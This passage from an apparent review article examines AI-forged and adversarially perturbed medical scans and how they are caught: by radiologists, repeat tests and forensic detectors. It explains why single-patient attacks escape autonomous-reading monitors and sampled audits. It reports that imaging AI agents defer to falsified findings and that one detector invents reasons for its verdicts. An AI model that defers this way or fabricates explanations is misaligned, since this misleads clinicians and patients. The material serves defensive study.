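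Readers can also correct software more readily than they correct each other. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) found that second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision when a wrong first opinion came from AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower when AI read first (80.8 against 85.0 per cent), because the software's threshold produced more false alarms. An earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues found that inaccurate advice harmed accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human.

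Even doctors who read an image correctly may act on a wrong risk estimate. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), doctors in training judged breast images alongside risk estimates, some of them wrong. Where they graded the image correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still followed the estimate 19.4 per cent of the time when deciding what to do next. A wrong estimate from a fooled model could therefore lead a patient to have an unnecessary biopsy or miss a necessary one.

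One remedy is to have radiologists record a finding before the software shows its own. Participants in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) read X-rays in this order. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points from their first answer to their last, and by 9.6 points among students. These drops are much smaller than those in the mammogram experiment, perhaps partly because participants had already committed to an answer, although the two studies differ in many other ways. When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 points, so hospitals have good reason to show the AI's answer after radiologists have recorded their own.

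The Singapore radiologists reported much faster with the software's draft in front of them, and they would lose much of that gain if they had to write their own report first. A hospital also cannot simply give the independent reading to another program. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a pilot test, indicates that AI agents that interpret scans can also defer to a false finding, and that how readily they do so depends on who supposedly supplied it.

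### Scans that no radiologist reads

In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received European certification for software that reports a mammogram as normal without a radiologist looking at it. The certificate covers organised screening but not women with symptoms, and every examination the software does not class as clearly normal still goes to at least one radiologist (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). About 97 per cent of screening mammograms are normal, so the software could in principle take over much of the reading.

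There is less evidence for letting the software read mammograms on its own than for using it as an aid. Vara's best-known study followed more than 460,000 women and compared ordinary double reading with double reading supported by AI. Constantin points out that this is a different use of the software from autonomous reading. Vara says in its announcement that screening programmes will not adopt autonomous reading immediately.

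Other fields had autonomous software earlier. Vara credits IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease, as the first such product in diagnostic imaging, and the Lithuanian company Oxipit has European certification for software that reports normal chest X-rays. Certification does not settle whether a hospital may use the software without a human check. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, explain that British radiation rules currently prevent autonomous reporting because they require a human to sign the report. An Oxipit case study describes a Leiden hospital where the software could clear 15 to 20 per cent of chest X-rays with a sensitivity of 99.9 per cent. The hospital still has a physician validate the results, because it understands Dutch law and the AI Act to require this. Vara argues instead that a system that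 continuously monitors the software provides the human oversight the AI Act requires.

AI-only reading removes the human check on cancers that a fooled model misses. If a perturbation makes the software class a visible cancer as clearly normal, no radiologist sees the image, and the woman may not have another mammogram for two years. If it makes the software flag a healthy mammogram, a radiologist will still see the case and can correct the error. AI-only reading makes less difference when an attacker has erased the cancer from the image, since a radiologist would probably have missed it too.

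Developers set these systems to be cautious. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which chest X-ray software had sensitivities above 99 per cent but specificities between 28 and 67 per cent, so between a third and nearly three quarters of normal films still went to a person. A cautious threshold helps against ordinary mistakes, because borderline films go to a radiologist. It helps less against a calculated perturbation, which can push the score far past any threshold, as in Finlayson and colleagues' study, where the classifiers gave wrong answers with full confidence.

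Vara's monitoring system tracks each screening site's equipment, cancer detection rate and recall rate, and returns the site to full reading by radiologists if these go outside set limits. It should detect a broken machine or an attack on many women at once, but it is unlikely to detect an attack on one woman. A site that averages 12 cancers a month will find between eight and 16 in most months by chance, so one hidden cancer would not stand out.

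Nash and colleagues point out that without radiologists' reports, hospitals can no longer check the software by comparing its results with them, and suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the films it has cleared. If they read 5 per cent, an attack on a single patient would escape the audit 95 per cent of the time. For an attack on 20 patients, the chance that at least one film would be selected is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰).

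### Recognising a fabricated X-ray

Radiologists cannot see a patient's true condition in a tampered image, but they might notice that something is wrong with it. Two studies published in 2026 tested whether radiologists could spot X-rays generated entirely by AI.

The first, which the RSNA announced in March, involved 17 radiologists from six countries and 264 X-rays, half of them real. Mickael Tordjman and colleagues made some of the fakes, which showed various parts of the body, with ChatGPT and the rest with RoentGen, a diffusion model for chest X-rays. They first asked the radiologists to judge the technical quality of the ChatGPT set, without mentioning fakes, and then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Only seven of the 17 (41 per cent) mentioned AI-generated images.

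Inattentional blindness may again be part of the reason. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, to the last scan, and 83 per cent of the radiologists missed it.

Once Tordjman and colleagues told them about the fakes, the radiologists sorted the images correctly 75 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 58 to 92 per cent on the ChatGPT set and from 62 to 78 per cent on the other set. Years of experience made no difference, but specialists in bones and joints did better than the others. The fakes tended to look too perfect, with unusually smooth bones, straight spines and symmetrical lungs. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify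 three out of four AI-generated images* describes a similar result for another diffusion model.

A warning seems to have helped these readers more than it helped Mirsky and colleagues' radiologists, who still misjudged most of the altered scans, and training clearly improved only one of Zhou and colleagues' five specialists. One likely reason for the difference is that a fully generated image can have flaws anywhere, whereas a forged nodule changes only a tiny part of a real scan.

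The second study supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues used two newer general-purpose image generators, from OpenAI and Google, to make 1,280 chest X-rays showing one of four conditions, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. They made half from a written description alone and half from the description plus a real, normal X-ray of someone of the same sex and similar age. Four radiologists judged these images, mixed with 320 real X-rays of patients with the same conditions. The radiologists knew they were looking for fakes but not how many there were.

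The four radiologists recognised 45.0 per cent of the fakes (sensitivity) and accepted 92.4 per cent of the real images (specificity). They caught 56.1 per cent of the images generated from text alone but only 34.0 per cent of those that started from a real X-ray. Each radiologist judged 640 fakes that started from a real X-ray. A radiologist with 13 years of experience caught 324 of them, and the one with four years caught 75.

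Wang and colleagues then showed each radiologist the fakes he or she had missed among those based on real X-rays. This time they paired each fake with a real X-ray of a patient with the same condition and asked which of the two was generated. The radiologists chose correctly in 79.1 per cent of the pairs for one generator and 84.4 per cent for the other.

These percentages are far higher than 34.0, but the task was easier. The radiologists knew that exactly one image in each pair was fake, so guessing would be right half the time. If radiologists recognised some fakes and guessed at the rest, a score of 79.1 per cent would mean they recognised about 58 per cent of the fakes, and 84.4 per cent would mean about 69 per cent. Individual scores ranged from 61.3 per cent, not much better than guessing, to 98.4 per cent.

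A hospital would naturally compare a suspicious X-ray with the same patient's previous one, but this comparison may reveal less than the one in the experiment. Wang and colleagues warn that people could alter their own normal X-ray to show disease in support of a claim. The ribs, heart and collarbones would then match those in the earlier X-ray.

### What a suspicion is worth

A radiologist who calls an X-ray fake may be right or wrong, and the odds depend on how common fakes are. If p is the share of images that are fake, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the share of suspicions that turn out to be correct is

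sp / ( sp + (1 − c)(1 − p) ).

If one image in 10,000 is fake, a million images include 100 fakes. Radiologists as accurate as those in Wang and colleagues' study would flag 45 of the fakes, along with 7.6 per cent of the 999,900 real images, or about 76,000. Only one flag in about 1,700 would be correct.

In the study, 80 per cent of the images were fake. The radiologists correctly flagged fakes 2,306 times and wrongly flagged real images 97 times, so 96 per cent of their flags were correct. With the same skill, almost all their flags would be wrong in a setting where fakes are very rare.

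| Share of images that are fake | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 80% (the study) | 96% |
| 50% | 86% |
| 1% | 6%, or one in 18 |
| 0.01% | 0.06%, or one in 1,700 |

Nobody has measured how common fabricated X-rays are in hospitals, so the figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption. The accuracy figures would also be different there. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a set made up mostly of fakes may have changed how alert their readers were and how readily they called an image fake. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026) cites a related finding from ordinary diagnosis that readers flag more images as abnormal when abnormal ones are more common. Radiologists who rarely meet a fake would probably have a false-alarm rate below 7.6 per cent but miss more than 55 per cent of the fakes.

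A hospital that wants its staff to report suspicious images has more to gain from reducing false alarms than from catching more fakes. Radiologists who caught every fake but wrongly flagged 7.6 per cent of real images would be right in about one of every 760 flags. If they caught only 45 per cent of fakes but wrongly flagged just one real image in 1,000, they would be right in about one of every 23.

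The third and second rows of the table are closer to an insurer's position. If an investigator already thinks a claim has an even chance of being fraudulent, a radiologist's flag raises that chance to 86 per cent. If the radiologist judges the X-ray to be real, there is still a 37 per cent chance that it is fake, because these readers missed more than half of the fakes.

### Fresh evidence about the patient

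A second look at the same file can correct a careless reading or a fooled model's error, but a doctor needs information from outside the file to find out whether the patient has the disease the image shows. The table compares a second look with the main sources of that information.

| Check | Disease added to the image | Disease erased from the image | Model fooled | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second look at the same file | only if the forgery has visible flaws | only if the erasure has visible flaws | yes, if the reader is independent | a few minutes of a radiologist's time |
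| Earlier scans | raises doubt if the disease appears too suddenly | yes, if the disease was already visible | sometimes, by showing that nothing has changed | a few minutes, and no risk to the patient |
| Repeat scan | yes | yes, if someone orders it | yes | days or weeks, and radiation for X-rays and CT |
| Laboratory tests | for some diseases | for some diseases | for some diseases | a blood or urine sample |
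| Biopsy | yes | no, since nobody knows where to take the sample | yes, if the software raised a false alarm | a needle or an operation, with a risk of injury |

Comparing a scan with the patient's earlier ones is the cheapest check, but it is informative only if the earlier scans were taken before the attack and the attacker has not altered them too. It is of little use for fast-changing conditions, since a lung that was normal last year may have collapsed this morning.

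A repeat scan is the most general check because it shows the body again. For a collapsed lung or a broken wrist, it takes minutes and a tiny dose of radiation. A low-dose chest CT gives about 1.5 millisieverts, roughly what people absorb from natural sources in six months, and a standard chest CT gives several times as much. MRI and ultrasound use no ionizing radiation. An intruder who still has access to the archive could add the nodule again, so the radiologist should look at the new images on the scanner's own console or have another hospital take them.

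A clear second scan does not prove that anyone tampered with the first, because infections can look like nodules and disappear within weeks. Investigators need a digital signature or the scanner's own copy of the first scan to tell a forgery from a recovery.

Blood tests can support or weaken a diagnosis of pneumonia or heart failure, but no routine blood test can confirm or rule out cancer in a single small nodule. Laboratory results reach the doctor by a different route from the images, so an attacker who controls only the image archive cannot change them to match a forged image.

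A biopsy gives the most definite answer about a suspected cancer but carries the greatest risk. When doctors take a needle sample from the lung, air leaks into the space around it in perhaps 15 to 25 per cent of patients, though most of them need no treatment. If the nodule was forged, doctors may never insert the needle, because they usually guide it with a new CT, which would not show the nodule. A biopsy can miss a real tumour, so one that finds no cancer does not prove that the nodule was forged.

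A scan with a tumour erased usually prompts none of these checks, though the patient's symptoms may still prompt them. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT even after a normal chest X-ray. A smoker without symptoms would have to wait for the next annual screening scan, by which time the cancer may have spread.

Scanning everyone twice would close that gap but do unacceptable harm. If one scan in 10,000 were forged, a hospital would have to repeat 10,000 low-dose CTs to find one forgery, giving patients a combined dose of about 15 sieverts. Radiation experts commonly estimate the risk of a fatal cancer at about 5 per cent per sievert, averaged over a population. The extra scans could therefore cause about 0.75 fatal cancers for each forgery found, or fewer among older patients, whose risk from radiation is lower.

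Repeat scans make more sense before an irreversible decision. Before removing part of a lung, a surgeon could insist on recent images taken and viewed separately from the first set, and many patients need another scan at that stage anyway. A suspected case of model fooling rarely requires a new scan, because a radiologist who has not seen the software's answer can usually tell from the original file whether the software was wrong.

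## Software that detects altered or synthetic images

A forensic detector estimates from the image itself whether someone altered or generated it. No hospital can rescan every patient to find one forgery in 10,000, but a detector could examine every file and pick out the few that need a closer check. Unlike a signature check, it needs no record from the scanner, so an insurer could also run it on an image of unknown origin.

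Developers build detectors for three tasks: finding fabricated images, edited regions in real scans, and adversarial perturbations. A detector that does well on one task may be useless for another.

### What detectors look for

Forensic programs for ordinary photographs often rely on noise. A camera sensor produces a fairly uniform noise pattern, so a patch with different noise probably came from somewhere else. *Back-in-Time Diffusion* (2024), a study that Mirsky co-wrote, explains why this works poorly on scans. CT slices are calculated rather than photographed, so their noise is uneven even when the scan is authentic. Two programs designed for photographs had AUCs of only 0.46 to 0.73 on altered CT and MRI scans.

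Many generative models build a picture by repeatedly enlarging a small grid of numbers, which can leave a faint regular pattern. People cannot see this pattern, but a program can reveal it by separating the picture into frequencies, from broad shapes to the finest detail. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CTForensics*, averaged the strength of each frequency across many CT slices. In authentic slices, the strength faded smoothly from coarse to fine detail. The averages for generated slices had streaks and uneven patches, which differed from one generator to the next.

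Edited anatomy can also be inconsistent with its surroundings. *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from the doctors who advised the team, such as a broken blood vessel in the retina, or a brain tumour that causes no swelling and does not push nearby tissue aside.

Another approach measures the error when a model rebuilds the image. *Back-in-Time Diffusion* trains a diffusion model only on authentic scans, then applies one step of the model's noise removal to a suspect image and measures how much the image changes. The model tends to change synthetic tissue more because it has learned only real tissue. An earlier method for ordinary pictures, described in *Time Step Generating* (2024), interprets the error the opposite way, assuming that a diffusion model rebuilds a real photograph less accurately than a generated one. A large error can therefore indicate either a real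 image or a fake one, depending on which images the model learned from.

### Images generated whole

*Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedForensics, a dataset of 116,000 images, half of them real and half from twelve generative models. It covers ultrasound, endoscopy, tissue slides, MRI, CT and X-rays. The paper's detector, DSKI, starts from CLIP, a general model trained on 400 million captioned images, and adds components that examine fine texture and noise. It also compares each new image with 16 real and 16 fake labelled examples.

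The detector DSKI classified 91.6 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 60.5 to 71.8 per cent for seven other detectors trained on the same data. Its accuracy ranged from 83.4 per cent on X-rays to 98.9 per cent on ultrasound. A radiologist, a pathologist and a gastroenterologist each judged 100 images of each type in their own field, half of them fake. They were right 72.3, 74.1 and 68.5 per cent of the time respectively, and DSKI's figures in the same fields were 89.8, 95.8 and 92.0 per cent. With one specialist per field, the test is a weak guide to how well specialists in general would do. The images were only 256 by 256 pixels, far smaller than the X-rays radiologists normally read.

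The CTForensics dataset contains 75,990 CT slices, and its test set covers ten generators. Eight produce whole images, and the other two insert or erase tumours in real scans. Li, Tan and colleagues built a detector, ESF-CTFD, that examines each slice at three sizes and analyses its frequencies. It averaged 96.0 per cent accuracy across the ten generators, although its training data included fakes from only one of them.

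### Edited regions in real scans

An edited scan gives a detector only a small altered area to find. *Back-in-Time Diffusion* reports average AUCs of 0.90 for inserted tumours and 0.96 for erased ones, but the second figure appears to leave out the hardest test. On lung scans from which CT-GAN had erased the tumour, the detector's AUC was 0.55, little better than guessing, and no competing method exceeded 0.60. Over all three sets of erased tumours, the main version of the detector averaged about 0.80. *Back-in-Time Diffusion* suggests that erasing a tumour leaves very little odd anatomy to find. The detector also examined only a patch around the area of interest, and in practice nobody knows where to look for a tumour that is no longer visible.

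Zingarini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023) used two GANs and a diffusion model to make M3Dsynth, a dataset of 8,577 altered lung CT scans. They tested a detector trained on AI-generated pictures of ordinary scenes, and it was right on 44.5 to 52.0 per cent of the images, about the same as guessing. After training on M3Dsynth, it scored between 91.6 and 99.5 per cent, although the researchers gave it the location of the altered region.

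Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), in *HexMIL*, designed a detector that learns to find altered regions without anyone outlining them in the training scans. HexMIL divides each slice into small overlapping squares and learns how much weight to give each square and each slice. Multiplying the two sets of weights produces a three-dimensional map of the most suspicious places. On altered scans from generators it had not trained on, the map correctly located the altered region 70.6 per cent of the time. Another version had a slightly higher AUC, but its map was correct only 6.0 per cent of the time, so a detector can be right about a scan while its map is misleading.

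Chen and colleagues tested the detection of edits made with newer tools. Their dataset, MedForge-90K, has 30,000 authentic images, 30,000 with a lesion added and 30,000 with one removed. It covers 19 diseases on chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs. The ten editing models include general-purpose products such as GPT-Image, which edit a picture from a written request. The detector, MedForge-Reasoner, is a vision-language model that first marks a suspicious area, then explains what is wrong with it and gives a verdict. It was right on 99.2 per cent of 30,000 test images. Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model that received written hints but no training on the data, was right on 69.2 per cent. Of MedForge-Reasoner's 89 false alarms, 55 came from photographs of healthy retinas.

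The detector was much less accurate at marking where an image had been edited than at judging whether it was fake. Chen and colleagues divided the area shared by each marked box and the true box by the total area the two covered. The median was 25 per cent, where 100 per cent is a perfect match. Their training method rewarded boxes that covered the edit and did not penalise large ones. Some editing models may also redraw the whole picture while visibly changing only one part, so a detector could recognise the fake without finding the lesion.

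### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation adds no false anatomy, so a detector has to find either the pattern of tiny changes or its effect on the diagnostic model. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) extends the work of Ma and colleagues by comparing five detectors trained on both clean and perturbed images. At one fixed perturbation size, the best detector correctly classified all the CT scans and mammograms and 90.0 per cent of the brain MRI scans. Smaller perturbations were harder to detect but did less harm to the diagnostic model.

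Joel and colleagues then compared detection with adversarial training. They mixed clean and perturbed images in equal numbers and measured how often the system gave the correct diagnosis. If the detector discarded a clean image, they counted that as an error.

| Images | No defence | Detector | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT | 50.6% | 75.6% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Mammograms | 50.2% | 76.4% | 66.6% | 70.4% |
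| Brain MRI | 50.0% | 74.1% | 87.9% | 80.0% |

The best choice depended on the type of image, and combining the two defences helped only with CT.

A newer method needs no second trained model. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, add faint random noise to an image and run the diagnostic model again. The model's score for an untouched image barely changes, but the score for an attacked image tends to move back towards its value before the attack. They repeat this eight times, take the median and flag any image whose score changes by more than a set amount.

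Across three neural networks, four attacks and three kinds of image (chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs), the method flagged 94.8 per cent of the perturbed images and 3.0 per cent of the clean ones. These averages include only attacks that changed the model's answer, which is reasonable because a failed attack misleads no one. In a separate test on chest X-rays that included failed attacks, the method flagged 86.1 per cent. The attacks stopped as soon as the answer changed, so the results apply mainly to images that had only just crossed the model's threshold.

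The million-pixel example cannot explain why the noise works, because random noise barely changes that classifier's score. The larger change in score in real networks must come from their non-linear operations, so it is harder to predict how the method would work on a different diagnostic model.

The noise test would not reveal a forged tumour. If the model detects a nodule because the image clearly shows one, a little noise should not change its output.

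### Unfamiliar generators, scanners and files

A forger can use a generator that the detector's developers never saw. The table compares how well detectors did on generators that were in their training data and on generators that were not. TruFor and Xception are existing detectors that Zingarini and colleagues retrained on one M3Dsynth generator at a time.

| Detector | What the figures measure | Generators in the training data | Other generators |
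|---|---|---|---|
| DSKI | accuracy | 91.6% | 86.6% |
| ESF-CTFD | accuracy | 100% | 95.6% on average, 80.8% at worst |
| MedForge-Reasoner | accuracy | 99.2% | 93.9%, in a test that also included familiar generators |
| TruFor | altered scans caught, with 1% false alarms | 99.4–100% | 89.1–99.9% |
| Xception | altered scans caught, with 1% false alarms | 96.9–99.8% | 37.8–97.7% |
| HexMIL | AUC | not part of its main comparison | 0.92 on average, 0.84 at worst |

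The MedForge figure probably understates the drop. Chen and colleagues left four of the ten editing models out of the training but tested on fakes from all ten. The detector recognised 94.9 per cent of the added lesions and 94.1 per cent of the removed ones. If it still caught about 99.2 per cent of the fakes from the six models used in training, it caught only about 86 to 88 per cent of those from the other four.

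ESF-CTFD did worst on MedSyn, which makes CT scans from written descriptions. The software still nearly always gave fakes higher scores than real slices, but the fixed threshold of 0.5 was in the wrong place. Zingarini and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the threshold on authentic scans alone, so that 1 per cent of them trigger a false alarm. A hospital could do the same with its own scans, without examples of the forger's work. Xception caught only 37.8 per cent with its threshold already set this way, so a better threshold would not help it.

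HexMIL's advantage over older detectors is uncertain. Pontorno and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.92 on unfamiliar generators, against 0.83 for the best competitor. When TruFor was trained on one of M3Dsynth's GANs and tested on the other, they measured an AUC of 0.84. In the same pairing, Zingarini and colleagues found that TruFor caught 95.9 per cent of altered scans while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of genuine ones. That implies an AUC of at least about 0.95 (0.959 × 0.99), which is higher than HexMIL's 0.92 on that pairing. The two teams may have trained TruFor differently or used different test scans, so part of HexMIL's lead may come from comparison with weak versions of its competitors.

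Detection depends on more than the generator's design. One of M3Dsynth's GANs uses the CT-GAN network, retrained on new data. When HexMIL was trained on scans from M3Dsynth's version and tested on the original CT-GAN scans, or the reverse, its AUCs were only 0.88 and 0.85. HexMIL did worst when trained on the original CT-GAN set, which has only about 100 altered scans.

Detectors built for AI-generated pictures of all kinds have the same weakness. Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Detectors Fail*, argue that adding training images is not enough unless the images vary in the right ways, and they steer a generator towards fakes that are hard for the detector to identify. Pilavcı, Mallet and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-distribution AI-generated image detection with zero-phase deconvolution for residual whitening*, filter out noise patterns specific to particular generators, which improved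 detection on unfamiliar generators by 12.6 per cent on average.

**Scanners.** There is much less evidence about unfamiliar scanners. HexMIL's training and test scans all come from one public collection of lung CTs, and Pontorno and colleagues list other hospitals, scanning protocols and parts of the body as untested. In CTForensics, every authentic slice comes from the CT-RATE collection, while the scans with tumours inserted or erased come from a different collection. ESF-CTFD could have classified some of those altered scans correctly just because they did not look like CT-RATE. The test cannot rule this out, because it includes no unaltered scans from the other collection. A hospital whose scanners produce different images might therefore get many false alarms.

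Chen and colleagues tested MedForge-Reasoner on four outside datasets, and it was 90.7 to 99.6 per cent accurate. It scored highest on a set apparently made with Nano-Banana, an editing model that also produced fakes for its training. The authentic images in two of the other sets came from the same hospital collection as MedForge's chest X-rays. These results are encouraging but do not show how the detector would handle scans from an unfamiliar hospital.

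Li, Tan and colleagues tested whether everyday changes to a file would defeat their detector, ESF-CTFD. Average accuracy fell from 96.0 per cent to 93.4 per cent with added noise and to 94.7 per cent with cropping. It hardly changed with blurring or JPEG compression, which were also part of the training. The researchers altered only about half the images, so accuracy on the altered ones probably fell about twice as far, by around 5 points for noise. ESF-CTFD first shrinks each slice to 128 by 128 pixels, so an 18-millimetre nodule that was 26 pixels wide becomes about six pixels wide. This probably matters little for detecting a slice generated whole, but it removes much of the evidence of a small edit.

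An attacker can also target the detector itself. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska expect their noise test to be hard to defeat, but they report no experiment that tests this.

### What to do with a flag

MedForge-Reasoner correctly identified 99.24 per cent of the authentic images in its main test. The paper's count of errors implies about 99.1 per cent, but the difference matters little here. If one image in 10,000 were forged, a million images would produce about 99 correct flags and 7,600 false ones. One flag in 78 would therefore be correct, compared with one in 1,700 for the radiologists in the study by Wang and colleagues. But when Chen and colleagues left four editing models out of the training, the detector wrongly flagged 7.1 per cent of authentic images, close to the radiologists' 7.6 per cent.

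At the lower false-alarm rate, a hospital that takes 300 images a day would get two or three flags a day. Staff could first compare each flagged file with the scanner's own copy or check the file's digital signature. If neither exists, they could compare it with the patient's earlier scans or, before irreversible treatment, take a new one. Delaying every flagged scan would do more harm than good, because nearly all of them would be authentic.

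Long CT scans would produce more false alarms, because HexMIL divides a scan into blocks of 32 slices and uses the highest score from any block. If each block had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, a 600-slice scan with 19 blocks would have a 17 per cent chance. The hospital would have to set the threshold for whole scans, as Zingarini and colleagues did.

Genuine scans reconstructed by a neural network might carry traces similar to those an image generator leaves, and the studies do not report how their detectors classify such scans. Before relying on a detector, a hospital should test it on a few thousand of its own scans.

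An insurer may see more forgeries than a hospital does. If one submitted image in 100 were forged, about 57 per cent of MedForge-Reasoner's flags would be correct. A flag would then justify asking the hospital for the original file, but not refusing the claim, because more than four in ten flagged images would be authentic. The insurer should not treat an unflagged image as proven authentic, because the forger may have used a tool whose forgeries the detector often misses.

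A detector's written explanation adds little to the evidence that a flagged image is altered or synthetic. Chen and colleagues trained one version of their detector without marked areas. Its verdicts were just as accurate, but the average score a language model gave its explanations fell from 90.2 to 53.9 out of 100. They conclude that this version tended to invent reasons for correct verdicts. An investigator should check that the flaw described is visible in the image before repeating it to a claimant or a court.
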